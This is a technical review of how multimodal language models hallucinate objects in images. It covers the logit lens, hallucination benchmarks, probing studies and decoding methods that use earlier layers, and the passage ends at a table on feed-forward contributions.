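# Correcting visual hallucinations with evidence from a multimodal model's earlier layers

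## What is a hallucinated token, and how can a layer be read before the last one?

A multimodal language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption, a long description, or an answer to a question. These models sometimes name things that are not in the image, which researchers call visual hallucination. Attempts to reduce it include better training data, checks on the finished text, and changes to how the model picks each word. Some methods of the last kind use the model's earlier layers, because those layers sometimes favour a correct word before the last layer favours a wrong one.

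Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, traced one such error, in which the model named a bird when the image showed a blue umbrella. They read off a next-word prediction after each layer and found that "umbrella" had a high probability from about layer 18, while "bird" became comparably likely only around layer 30. Over the last few layers, the probability of "umbrella" dropped sharply and ended below that of "bird". This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

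"Bird" is a hallucinated token here, meaning a generated word or word piece that asserts something the image does not show. Language models write one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments, so a rare word may take several steps. A hallucinated token can also get an attribute wrong, as when "green" overtook "blue" in the same example. Most measurements concern objects, though. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as content inconsistent with the objects in the image. Leaving out a visible object does not count as object hallucination.

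Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, named two main likely causes of a hallucinated word such as "bird". The model may misclassify what is in the picture, or it may follow its language prior, which is its expectation of the next word from text alone. In one of their examples, a captioning model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A separate image classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table for that picture, while a text-only model, given just the preceding words, ranked "fork" first.

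### From image to next word

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used as the test case in much of this research, has three parts. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists them as a 24-layer image encoder, a small two-layer network called the projector, and a 32-layer language model, Vicuna-7B, with about seven billion parameters. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patches (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector per patch. The projector maps these vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, and the resulting vectors are called image tokens. The language model receives the image and text tokens in one sequence and processes both with the same layers.

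In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector in nine captioning models, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. The models produced reasonable captions. A language model trained only on text can therefore process images without any change to its weights, and it keeps the expectations it learned from text.

Inside the language model, each layer does two things. An attention step moves information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Attention is thus the only route by which the content of the image tokens reaches the position where the model predicts its next word. Neither step overwrites what was there before. If hᵢ is the hidden state (the vector at one position) after layer i, then

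hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁),

where Fᵢ stands for everything layer i computes. The hidden state is a running sum, usually known as the residual stream, and each layer adds an update to it.

After the last layer, the output head φ normalises the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix, giving one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. In a 32-layer model, p = softmax(φ(h₃₂)). Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If, to use invented numbers, "bird" has a logit of 12 and "umbrella" has a logit of 11, "bird" is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "umbrella". Adding 1.5 to the logit of "umbrella" makes it about 1.6 times as probable as "bird". Corrections from earlier layers shift logits in this way.

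A decoding strategy then turns the probabilities into text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, survey the common ones:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, uses it in evaluation so that others can reproduce the results.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sentences alive and finally returns the one with the highest overall probability.
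- Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.9, and draws one of them at random.

Whichever strategy is used, the chosen token is added to the input for the next step. Once the model has generated "bird", it predicts the rest of the description from an input that includes that word.

### The logit lens

All the hidden states in a model have the same width, so nothing prevents anyone from applying the output head too soon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens. The prediction for layer i is

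pᵢ = softmax(φ(hᵢ)),

the ordinary output formula with an earlier hidden state in place of the last one. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, a method that subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one, use the same formula under the name of early exit. That name comes from work on saving computation, where the model really does stop at layer i. For correcting hallucinations all the layers run, and the early prediction is an extra reading along the way.

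In GPT-2, the readings from very early layers were sometimes nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and layers after those gave better ones. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top guess was "oreceptor", while later layers had the correct "oregressive".

The lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its hidden vectors arbitrarily at every layer, and the lens would return meaningless results. Nostalgebraist explains the lens's success by the residual sum. Since each layer only adds to what it receives, passing a vector on unchanged is easy to learn, and this tends to keep all the layers in one coordinate system. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

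The same sum explains where the lens fails. Written out, the final state of a 32-layer model is

h₃₂ = hᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁(hᵢ) + … + F₃₂(h₃₁),

and the lens sets every term after hᵢ to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add something substantial on average, the head receives a kind of vector it never met in training. The earlier the layer, the more terms are missing. They also found that the statistics of hidden states drift with depth, often with a sharp change at the final layer, so the head may misread an early state even when the information is there.

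The resulting errors can be large. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text model, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits, where bits measure how far apart two distributions are. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the same as the input token.

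The logit lens has a similar weakness on image tokens. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the top five words from a lens matched the image patch they came from. In the lower layers of all nine of their models, the logit lens gave a sensible reading for fewer than a quarter of the image tokens. At layers 24 and 30, the share reached 60–80 percent in the models built on OLMo, an open language model. Yet when they compared the same hidden states with a large store of hidden states from ordinary sentences, most image tokens were interpretable at every layer. A meaningless reading from an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer holds no meaningful information. These figures are for image-token positions, though, while the correction methods read the last position, where the model predicts the next word and the head is used more nearly as it normally is.

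Even when the logit lens works well, it predicts the next word, which may differ from what the state encodes. In one test image with printed text, at a patch showing the word "couch", the comparison with stored sentences returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues also reads hidden states, but it needs training. It applies a learned correction to each layer's hidden state before the head, giving softmax(φ(Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)). The matrix Aᵢ and vector bᵢ are fitted so that the result matches the final layer's distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the final output much better than the plain lens does. But its training target includes the final layer's mistakes, so it might remove the disagreement between layers that a method for correcting hallucinations needs. In tests on image tokens, it did not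 make them any easier to read.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with labels from outside the model, such as whether a named object is present in the image. It predicts only that label, not a distribution over words. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that later layers use it, because the probe may rely on features that don't affect the model's output.

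### What a correction needs

Correcting the output with earlier layers is attractive because it requires no retraining and little extra computation. The model already computes the hidden states at every decoding step, so the additional work is mostly applying the output head a few more times within the same run. DeCo, the method from *MLLM Can See?*, adds an earlier layer's logits to the final ones and takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding.

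Using the method requires access to the model's hidden states and output head. Anyone can get these from a model with published weights, and developers have them for their own models. A customer who gets only text back from a closed model over the internet cannot use the method.

### How researchers count hallucinations

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, the oldest of the common measures, for image captions. A program extracts the objects a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto the 80 object categories of the COCO image collection, and checks the objects against human captions and object labels for the same image. The instance score, CHAIRi, is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. The sentence score, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Lower scores are better.

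In their example, a woman is talking on a cell phone. One model's caption describes her as sitting on a bench that is not there. It mentions three objects (person, phone, bench) and one is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1. Another model's caption mentions only the woman and the phone, and scores 0 on both. Pooled, the two captions have a CHAIRi of 1/5 and a CHAIRs of 1/2. If a caption called a blue umbrella green, neither metric would count the error.

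CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA model for "a short caption", 32.7 percent of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and the figure rose to 62.7 percent. Recent work therefore tends to standardize the conditions. According to *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), the usual ones are a request to describe the image in detail and a limit of 512 new tokens. A method can still lower its score by making the model mention less, so *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) pairs each error score with a measure of how much the same response covers.

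AMBER has such a pairing built in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images and used the prompt "Describe this image." They report four scores for the descriptions:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image.
- Cover is the share of the annotated objects that the response mentions, and the only one of the four where higher is better.
- Hal is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object.
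- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list, drawn up by the annotators for each image, of absent things a model is likely to imagine there.

AMBER computes its scores for each image and then averages them, whereas the original CHAIR pools the objects from all images first, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The two captions above would score 1/6 under AMBER's rule instead of 1/5, so CHAIR figures from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable.

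Hal and Cover should be read together. In the original AMBER results, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.8 percent, a Cover of 51.0 and a Hal of 36.4. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, *SAVAA* (2026) reports 7.7, 73.6 and 59.2. The newer model names far more of the objects present and errs about as often per object, so more of its descriptions contain an error. If each named object had an independent 7.7 percent chance of being wrong, a description naming five objects would contain an error 33 percent of the time, and one naming eleven would contain an error 59 percent of the time.

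POPE, a test proposed by Li and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" Each of 500 COCO images gets six questions, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random in the random split. In the popular split they are the most frequent objects in the collection, and in the adversarial split they are those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The later splits are harder. InstructBLIP, the best model in the original test, scored 89.3, 83.5 and 78.5 respectively. A common extension to two more image collections, described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), brings the total to 27,000 questions.

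The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers. A model that always answers yes is right half the time but still gets an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA answered yes to more than 95 percent of the questions under the standard wording, which kept its F1 close to that value. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, which they based on LLaVA's F1 moving only between 66.7 and 68.7 over four wordings of the question.

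*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is broader than POPE, with handwritten yes-or-no questions for 14 subtasks of perception and cognition. Each subtask is worth 200 points, for a total of 2,800, according to *MM-LIMA* (2023). Work on hallucination often reports only the four subtasks on existence, count, position and colour, a subset that *Generate, but Verify* (2025) calls MME-Hall. In both benchmarks, a correction from an earlier layer has to get one token right, "yes" or "no", whereas in a caption it acts on every token, including the many that have nothing to do with the image.

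## Do earlier layers recognise what the final answer gets wrong?

The umbrella that the model called a bird is a single case, but several teams have looked for the same pattern in larger sets of errors. Their results are easy to confuse because "an earlier layer had the right answer" can mean three things. The hidden states of the image tokens that cover the umbrella may encode that it is an umbrella. A probe may be able to detect the umbrella from the hidden state at the last position. Or the logit lens at that position may rank "umbrella" above "bird".

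An earlier layer can contain the right information without its logits favouring the right word. Attention may never move what the image tokens contain to the last position. Even at that position, information that later layers rely on may not appear as a top-ranked word, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts. Layer mixing adds an earlier layer's logits to the final ones, so it helps only where the earlier logits favour the right word, and it cannot directly use a fact that only a trained probe can find.

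### The two experiments behind DeCo

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published two experiments on LLaVA-1.5 alongside DeCo. In one, they gave the model an image and the text "The image contains" followed by the name of an object. They then trained one probe per layer to predict whether the object was in the image from the hidden state at the end of the text. The training data were 1,200 object-label pairs from COCO, balanced between present and absent objects.

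They tested the 32 probes on POPE's three splits and on AMBER. For AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 first described the images, and the probes then classified the objects it had named as real or invented. The best probe was right about roughly 80 percent of the non-existent objects, even though the model had included them in its descriptions. Accuracy was higher before the final layers and gradually declined towards the end. A LLaVA version with 336-pixel images also did better on non-existent objects than one with 224-pixel images. This suggests that the probes picked up visual detail, although the two versions also differ in their language-model weights.

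This task is easier than captioning because the object's name is already in the input, so the probe only has to check it against the image. A model writing a caption has to choose the name from its whole vocabulary. Some of the 80 percent may also come from the names themselves, because a probe can learn that certain objects are often absent.

The other experiment, an early-exit study, was closer to actual captioning. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random COCO images, collected the objects it hallucinated, and cut the text just before each one. From "Additionally, there is a car." they kept "Additionally, there is a" and gave it back to the model with the image. They then applied the logit lens at every layer, considering only the top tokens that together held about 90 percent of the final layer's probability. They counted a true token as active at a layer if its probability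 there exceeded that of the leading hallucinated token by a set threshold. Active true tokens appeared mostly at layers 20 to 28.

They also tried to identify the true token by picking whichever candidate reaches the highest probability anywhere in a range of layers. This picked a true token 61.69 percent of the time for layers 20–28 and 71.14 percent of the time for layers 15–28. They give no chance level, but with one true and one hallucinated candidate, a random pick would be right half the time, so 61.69 percent may be only a modest improvement.

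Wang and colleagues calculated all of these figures using only cases in which at least one true token was already among the final layer's candidates. In an invented example, the image shows a bench, and the final layer gives "car" a probability of 0.7 and "bench" 0.25. This case is included because "bench" is a candidate. If the final layer gave "car" 0.95 instead, "car" would be the only candidate and the case would be excluded, however strongly layer 22 favoured "bench". Most cases in which no layer favoured a true token are also excluded.

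The experiment therefore covers only errors in which the final layer still ranked a true word among its likely candidates, and leaves out the errors the model made with the most confidence. Because the paper doesn't report how many hallucinations passed the filter, readers can't use the hit rates to calculate what share of all hallucinations an earlier layer could correct. The study also examined only errors, so it can't show how often an earlier layer ranks a wrong word above the right one when the final answer is correct.

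Wang and colleagues repeated the prediction without the image to find out what pushed the true tokens down. The leading hallucinated token was still among the candidates in 91.05 percent of cases, which they took as a sign of the language prior. That criterion is easy to meet, though, because many nouns are plausible after "there is a" when the model has no image, and a token can be among them without being the top prediction.

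### Evidence in the image tokens

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, read the image tokens instead of the last position. Using 6,074 photographs, they asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object, and listed the possible answers in the question. LLaVA got 39.2 percent of the questions wrong. For each error, they wanted to know whether the image tokens had held enough evidence for the right answer.

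Image tokens come before the question in the input, so their hidden states can't depend on the question. They contain only information from the image and from the model's processing of it.

VELens, the probe in this study, applies the output head to each image token inside the object's marked region and checks where the right value ranks among the alternatives. If the traffic light is red and "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the token scores about 0.8. VELens averages these scores over the region to get one number per layer, and a small classifier turns the numbers from all layers into a yes or no. An error counts as "encoded but unused" only if the probes detect both the right value and the object itself.

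Veikherman and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined probe reached 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. On LLaVA's colours, a version that used the highest probability the logit lens gave the right word scored 0.79, while the ranks scored 0.97. A word can rank first even when its probability is tiny, so methods that look at probabilities may miss evidence that is visible in the ranks.

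By this measure, the image tokens held the evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. But a probe can miss evidence that is there or respond to a misleading cue, so the study derives a lower bound on the true share, μ.

The probe finds nothing when the evidence is missing and the probe is right, or when the evidence is present and the probe overlooks it. Let n be the share of errors in which it finds nothing, and let s be how often it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. Dropping the overlooked cases leaves

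n ≥ s × (1 − μ).

Nobody can measure s, because nobody knows in which errors the evidence is missing. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with something they can measure. They add noise to the object, enough to degrade it visibly but not enough to make it unrecognisable, and count how often the probe then finds nothing. Call this share n₋. They assume that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as when noise has merely weakened it, so that s ≥ n₋. It follows that

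μ ≥ 1 − n / n₋.

For LLaVA, n is 100 − 84.4 = 15.6 percent. The published lower bound of 77.5 percent implies that n₋ was about 69 percent, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 ≈ 0.775. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0 percent. The upper bound comes from the reverse procedure, which blurs the surroundings to make the object stand out. In LLaVA, this raised the detection rate only from 86.5 to 88.8 percent, so the upper bound is not very informative.

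The lower bound depends on an assumption that might be wrong. For example, the image tokens might have lost a banana's colour but still indicate that it is a banana. The language model associates bananas with yellow, so the probe may detect "yellow" anyway. Noise that obscures the banana would also weaken the effect of this association. The probe would then fail to detect "yellow" more often on noisy images than on clean images whose tokens have lost the colour, and the true share could be below 77.5 percent.

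When Veikherman and colleagues trained classifiers on single layers, they found that the visual evidence generally became easier to read towards the upper layers. In Qwen, material was easy to read early, while the evidence for colour and for the object itself rose sharply near the final layers. No layer was best for every model and attribute. These results give no sign that visual evidence in the image tokens fades with depth.

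In a further test, the researchers made every text token attend more strongly to the object's region. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others, but it also made about 5 percent of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had found evidence supports the diagnosis, although about three quarters of those errors remained. The test also required someone to mark the object first.

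The published VELens figures cover questions about the colours, materials and shapes of real objects, whose image regions a probe can inspect. They don't transfer directly to invented objects in captions, because a hallucinated bird, for example, has no region to inspect. VELens could look for a real object that the model failed to name, such as an umbrella, but the figures don't cover that task.

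### What a probe can read at the last position

Several studies from 2026 repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on the text side, where DeCo and similar methods intervene. In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured object recognition on POPE at each layer. Accuracy fell by 4.45 percent after peaking at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5, and by 11.12 percent after peaking at layer 17 in the newer LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers call this "seeing-then-forgetting" and use it as the basis for DAID, a decoding method that selects layers by their attention to the image.

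The peak in LLaVA-1.5 falls within the range of layers 20 to 28 from the early-exit study. It is also the layer where the model's attention to image tokens was highest. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) similarly found that object words attended to the image mainly at layers 20 to 27, while other words attended to it very little.

Wu and colleagues also decoded answers from each layer and measured the hallucination rate, which only partly matched the drop in recognition. In LLaVA-NeXT the rate rose again in the deeper layers, as that drop would suggest. In LLaVA-1.5, the model used in DeCo's original experiments, it generally kept falling with depth, even though the last layers lost some recognition accuracy. Early layers had the highest rates, up to 60.87 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and 44.44 percent in LLaVA-NeXT. But answers decoded from early layers are often meaningless, so these figures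 may reflect the decoding method as much as the model.

In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) tested more recent models. They trained linear probes to separate hallucinated objects from real ones, using the hidden state at the first token of an object's name after the model had written it. The probes worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6 in all four models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In a 32-layer model, this means layers 13 to 19, earlier than the range DeCo uses. The mid-depth peak is therefore not specific to LLaVA. As in DeCo's probing experiment, however, the probe classifies a word the model has already written, so its result comes one step too late to determine what the model should write.

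Wang and Lai also asked each model, in a separate question, whether the object was in the image. The models answered no for 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had hallucinated. This check needs no access to earlier layers. The final layer gives the right answer in about half the cases when asked separately, so information being destroyed in the last layers does not fully explain the hallucinations.

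For the other hallucinations, the model still answered yes, often with a probability as high as for real objects. A probe trained on hidden states without human labels placed 68–82 percent of these confident hallucinations among the 35 percent of objects it rated riskiest, compared with only 17–29 percent of the real objects that the model also affirmed. The middle layers therefore contain some information about errors that is missing from the model's yes-or-no answer.

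Other results show readability rising with depth instead. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight models and 10,000 image-question pairs to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would contain a hallucination. The probes read the last token of the question at five depths. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC rose at every step, from 0.7165 at the first layer to 0.9247 halfway up and 0.9349 at the last. It also rose substantially with depth in most of the other models, though in some it peaked before the last layer. Phi-4-VL peaked at three quarters of its depth. Molmo peaked at half, where its AUROC was 0.9365, compared with 0.9193 at the last layer.

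This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the probes only predicted whether the model would make a mistake, which doesn't require knowing what the image shows. Two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and a late hidden state contains the answer the model is about to give. If a model says "yes" too readily, knowing that it will say "yes" helps to predict an error. The type of question also helps, since error rates ranged from about 6 percent in the easiest category to 47 percent for questions about time and video. Within that last category, the probes did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.456.

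Kogilathota and colleagues also read the last image token, where most models stayed around 0.65 to 0.70 at every depth. These scores look much weaker than the VELens result, but that one token may have little to do with the object in question, while VELens averages over the object's region and is given the answer to look for.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) also found that late layers were better for probing whether an answer was correct in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. On POPE's adversarial questions, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.956 in LLaVA and 0.971 in Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 in PaliGemma. The researchers recommend probing layer 31 of 32 in LLaVA, 25 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and 15 of 18 in PaliGemma.

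They then switched off the units the probes relied on most. In LLaVA, switching off five units lowered accuracy from 100 to 91.7 percent on the object-identification questions in a 200-question test. Switching off ten made no difference in Qwen2-VL and lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points. A probe's success can thus depend on units that the model barely needs for its answer.

### Does the right word lead the ranking?

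Mann and colleagues also measured the vocabulary ranking itself. At each layer, they applied the logit lens at the answer position and took the difference between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor:

margin at layer i = logitᵢ(correct answer) − highest logitᵢ of any other token.

A positive margin means that the correct answer leads. In LLaVA-1.5, the correct answer hardly stood out in layers 0 to 16, started to emerge around layer 21, and had its largest margin, 9.20, at layer 31 of 32. In Qwen2-VL, the largest margin, 8.40, also came at the end, at layer 27 of 28. If the final layers routinely suppressed the correct answer, the margin should instead peak at an intermediate layer and then shrink. Only PaliGemma's margin peaked earlier, reaching 10.85 at layer 14 of 18 and then partly declining.

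The curves average over all the POPE-Adversarial questions, including those the model got right. The average can grow because the margin grows on most questions, even if it shrinks on the rest, so the curves don't rule out DeCo's assumption that the correct answer fades specifically in the errors. They show that in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL the last layers usually increase the correct answer's margin. PaliGemma's average declines after layer 14, so its margin probably also shrinks in late layers on many questions it answers correctly. A shrinking margin therefore can't serve as a sign of error by itself.

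One PaliGemma error does follow the same pattern as the umbrella example. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, the model answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". The logit for "yes" rose through layers 0 to 10, but by layer 14 the logit for "no" was 9.57 higher. Both examples were chosen, so the early-exit study, with its filtered cases, remains the more systematic evidence that a true word leads at an intermediate layer before the model writes a false one.

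In the same study, the margin alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.722 in LLaVA and 0.634 in Qwen2-VL, far below the trained probes' 0.956 and 0.971, so the ranking misses much of what the probes detect. (These margins presumably come from before the last layer, because at the last layer the sign of the margin largely decides whether the answer is right.) A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well layer mixing will work, because mixing can only use what the output head reads.

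Newer models also show differences between layers under the logit lens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes layers that push towards answers faithful to the image from layers that push towards errors from the language prior. As expected if the distinction is real, the contributions of these layers shifted direction between correct and hallucinated answers in LLaVA, Qwen3-VL and two sizes of InternVL3, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 1.25. This shift could occur even if the right word was never the top prediction at any layer, so it is better evidence that layers compete than that earlier layers had the correct answer and later layers lost it.

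Llama-3.2-Vision was the exception, with an effect of 0.18 that was not statistically significant. It receives the image through cross-attention layers placed between its ordinary layers, so its layers don't form the single sequence of predictions that the logit lens reads.

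## Why does visual evidence lose influence with depth?

Researchers often write that visual evidence "fades" in a model's later layers, but they use the word for three different changes. Later layers may pay less attention to the image tokens. Image information may move into the hidden states of the text tokens, so that the model no longer needs the image tokens. Or a wrong word may overtake the correct one, as "bird" overtook "umbrella". Only this last change is an error in itself. A model that has already copied the image information it needs into the last token position can ignore the image in later layers and still answer correctly.

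The image's influence can change from layer to layer while the model predicts one word. It can also change from word to word over a long answer, because the text grows while the image stays the same size. Corrections that use earlier layers work within a single prediction, so the change across layers matters most for them.

### Image information moves into the text positions

In *YARD*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which hidden states are still needed at a given layer by setting either all the image states or all the text states to zero there and running the remaining layers. Zeroing the image states at the first layer clearly lowered performance, but zeroing them near the output had only a limited effect. When they zeroed the text states instead, accuracy and F1 both fell to 0. They conclude that by the late layers the text positions have absorbed most of the visual evidence the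 task requires.

The result for the image states supports that conclusion. The result for the text states supports it less than it seems to, because the text states include the question and the last position, from which the model predicts its answer. Zeroing them would break even a model that used visual evidence only in the last few layers.

Zeros are also unlike anything the later layers normally receive. In *EviAnchor*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2027) replaced the image-token states in a window of layers with more natural ones, taken from a blank image, and measured how much the model's decision changed. They also paired images that show opposite facts, let the text attend to the image only before or only after a given layer, and measured how well the model still told the two images apart. Both tests indicate that the model writes most visual information into the answer-side states in the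 first half of its layers.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated how much the two groups of positions reveal about the correct answer at each layer. If V is the average hidden state of the image tokens, L that of the question tokens, and Y the answer, the information splits into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.

R is the information that the image positions and the text positions each provide on their own, U_V is what only the image positions provide, U_L is what only the text positions provide, and S is what appears only when the two are combined. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, U_V peaked early and then shrank, while U_L rose sharply in the late layers. At the last layer, U_L made up about 82 percent of the total, U_V about 6 percent and S less than 2 percent.

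U_L measures where information is held, regardless of its origin, so the 82 percent is not necessarily the share of the answer that comes from the language prior. For example, if information about a traffic light's colour has moved from the image to the text positions, it can count towards U_L. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as a translation of visual evidence into language.

U_V can fall without the image tokens losing any information. The image tokens together hold R + U_V, so when the text positions acquire a fact that the image tokens also hold, that fact moves from U_V to R. U_V can therefore shrink even though the VELens probes found visual evidence easier to read from the image tokens in the upper layers. Averaging over all the image tokens may also hide an object that covers only a few of them.

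To test causality, the researchers blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens. U_V then rose, as expected if the evidence could no longer leave the image positions. The effect was strongest on tasks that depend most on vision.

Transfer is less complete when the model writes more than one word. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed all the image tokens after a chosen layer in models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. As they removed the tokens at earlier layers, single-token answers got worse only gradually. Captions of the same images declined much more, and approached normal quality only when the image tokens stayed until the later layers. A caption needs new visual evidence for many of its words, and a changed word affects everything after it.

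However, the later layers don't seem to need the image tokens to be processed further. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced a late layer's image-token states with those from an earlier layer, the captions kept almost exactly the same meaning. When they did the same with text tokens, the output changed more as the distance between the two layers grew.

The YARD result, measured as accuracy and F1, should therefore not be applied directly to the long descriptions that CHAIR scores. Jia and colleagues show one such description, in which removing the image states from the late layers left the invented objects nearly unchanged. Those objects evidently didn't depend on the image states in those layers, but one example can't show whether this is typical.

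### Some errors begin with the wrong part of the image

Evidence can only move to the last position if the model attends to the right part of the image. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in LLaVA-1.5-7B before introducing VEGD, a decoding method that steers attention. They used POPE's adversarial questions. Of the 1,263 questions about objects visible in the image, the model answered 1,200 correctly and 63 incorrectly. The researchers matched each error with a correct answer about the same kind of object at a similar size.

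For each case, they masked either the object or a control region of equal area and measured how much the "yes" logit fell relative to the "no" logit. When the model had answered correctly, this drop was 3.32 larger with the object masked than with the control masked, but when it had answered incorrectly, the drop was only 0.57 larger. The object therefore had little effect on the wrong answers, even though it was in the picture.

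They then calculated how much attention the object received at each layer for its size:

enrichment = log₂(object's share of image attention / object's share of image patches).

An object that covers 5 percent of the patches and receives 10 percent of the image attention has an enrichment of 1. Average enrichment was 0.79 higher in correct cases than in incorrect ones over layers 10 to 20, and 0.32 higher over layers 21 to 31. Because enrichment is a logarithm, these gaps mean that the object's relative attention was about 1.7 times as high in correct cases in the middle layers, and about 1.25 times as high in the later layers.

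Li and colleagues take this as a sign that access to the evidence weakens towards the output. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.43 to 1.17 and 0.03 to 0.61, overlap, and the analysis gives no interval for the drop itself. Transfer would also produce a smaller late gap, because attending to the object is less useful once the model has collected its evidence.

The gap in the middle layers is more informative because the model was already attending less to the object there in the cases it would get wrong, so part of the failure came before any late suppression. These 63 errors are also all misses, in which the model answered "no" about something visible, so they are not object hallucinations.

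Li and colleagues studied hallucinated objects using the 1,500 questions about absent objects, 453 of which the model wrongly answered "yes". They masked the visible object that received the most attention relative to its size in the middle layers. In 136 matched cases, this corrected 32 wrong answers (23.5 percent), while masking a control region corrected 3 (2.2 percent).

Some hallucinations come from the image itself. When asked about a bicycle that wasn't in the image, the model could attend to a motorcycle, and when asked about an absent snowboard, it could attend to skis. The language prior alone can't explain these answers, since masking part of the image changed them. But about three quarters of the wrong answers in this subset remained after masking, so they may have other causes.

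*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) also reports misdirected attention. It treats interactions between image patches as a network and calculates the share of connections that involve regions relevant to the question. The share was 13.1 percent for correct answers and 4.2 percent for incorrect ones.

But a model can attend to the right region and still describe it incorrectly. Lv, Feng and colleagues (*SPD-Faith Bench*, 2026) asked models to compare nearly identical images, and found cases in which the attention map covered the changed object but the model gave it the wrong attribute. Work on LaSCD, another decoding method, likewise found that attention to the image can stay high during a hallucination.

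### Do feed-forward blocks write the language prior?

Another explanation places the problem in the feed-forward steps. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, applied the logit lens before and after every attention and feed-forward step in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each step, they calculated

contribution = change in logit(correct answer) − change in logit(incorrect answer).

A positive number means the step favoured the correct answer. The analysis used 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which the model got 40 right and 10 wrong.

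| Step | Correct answers (40) | Wrong answers (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
| Feed-forward, layer 18 alone | +6.0 | −2.4 |

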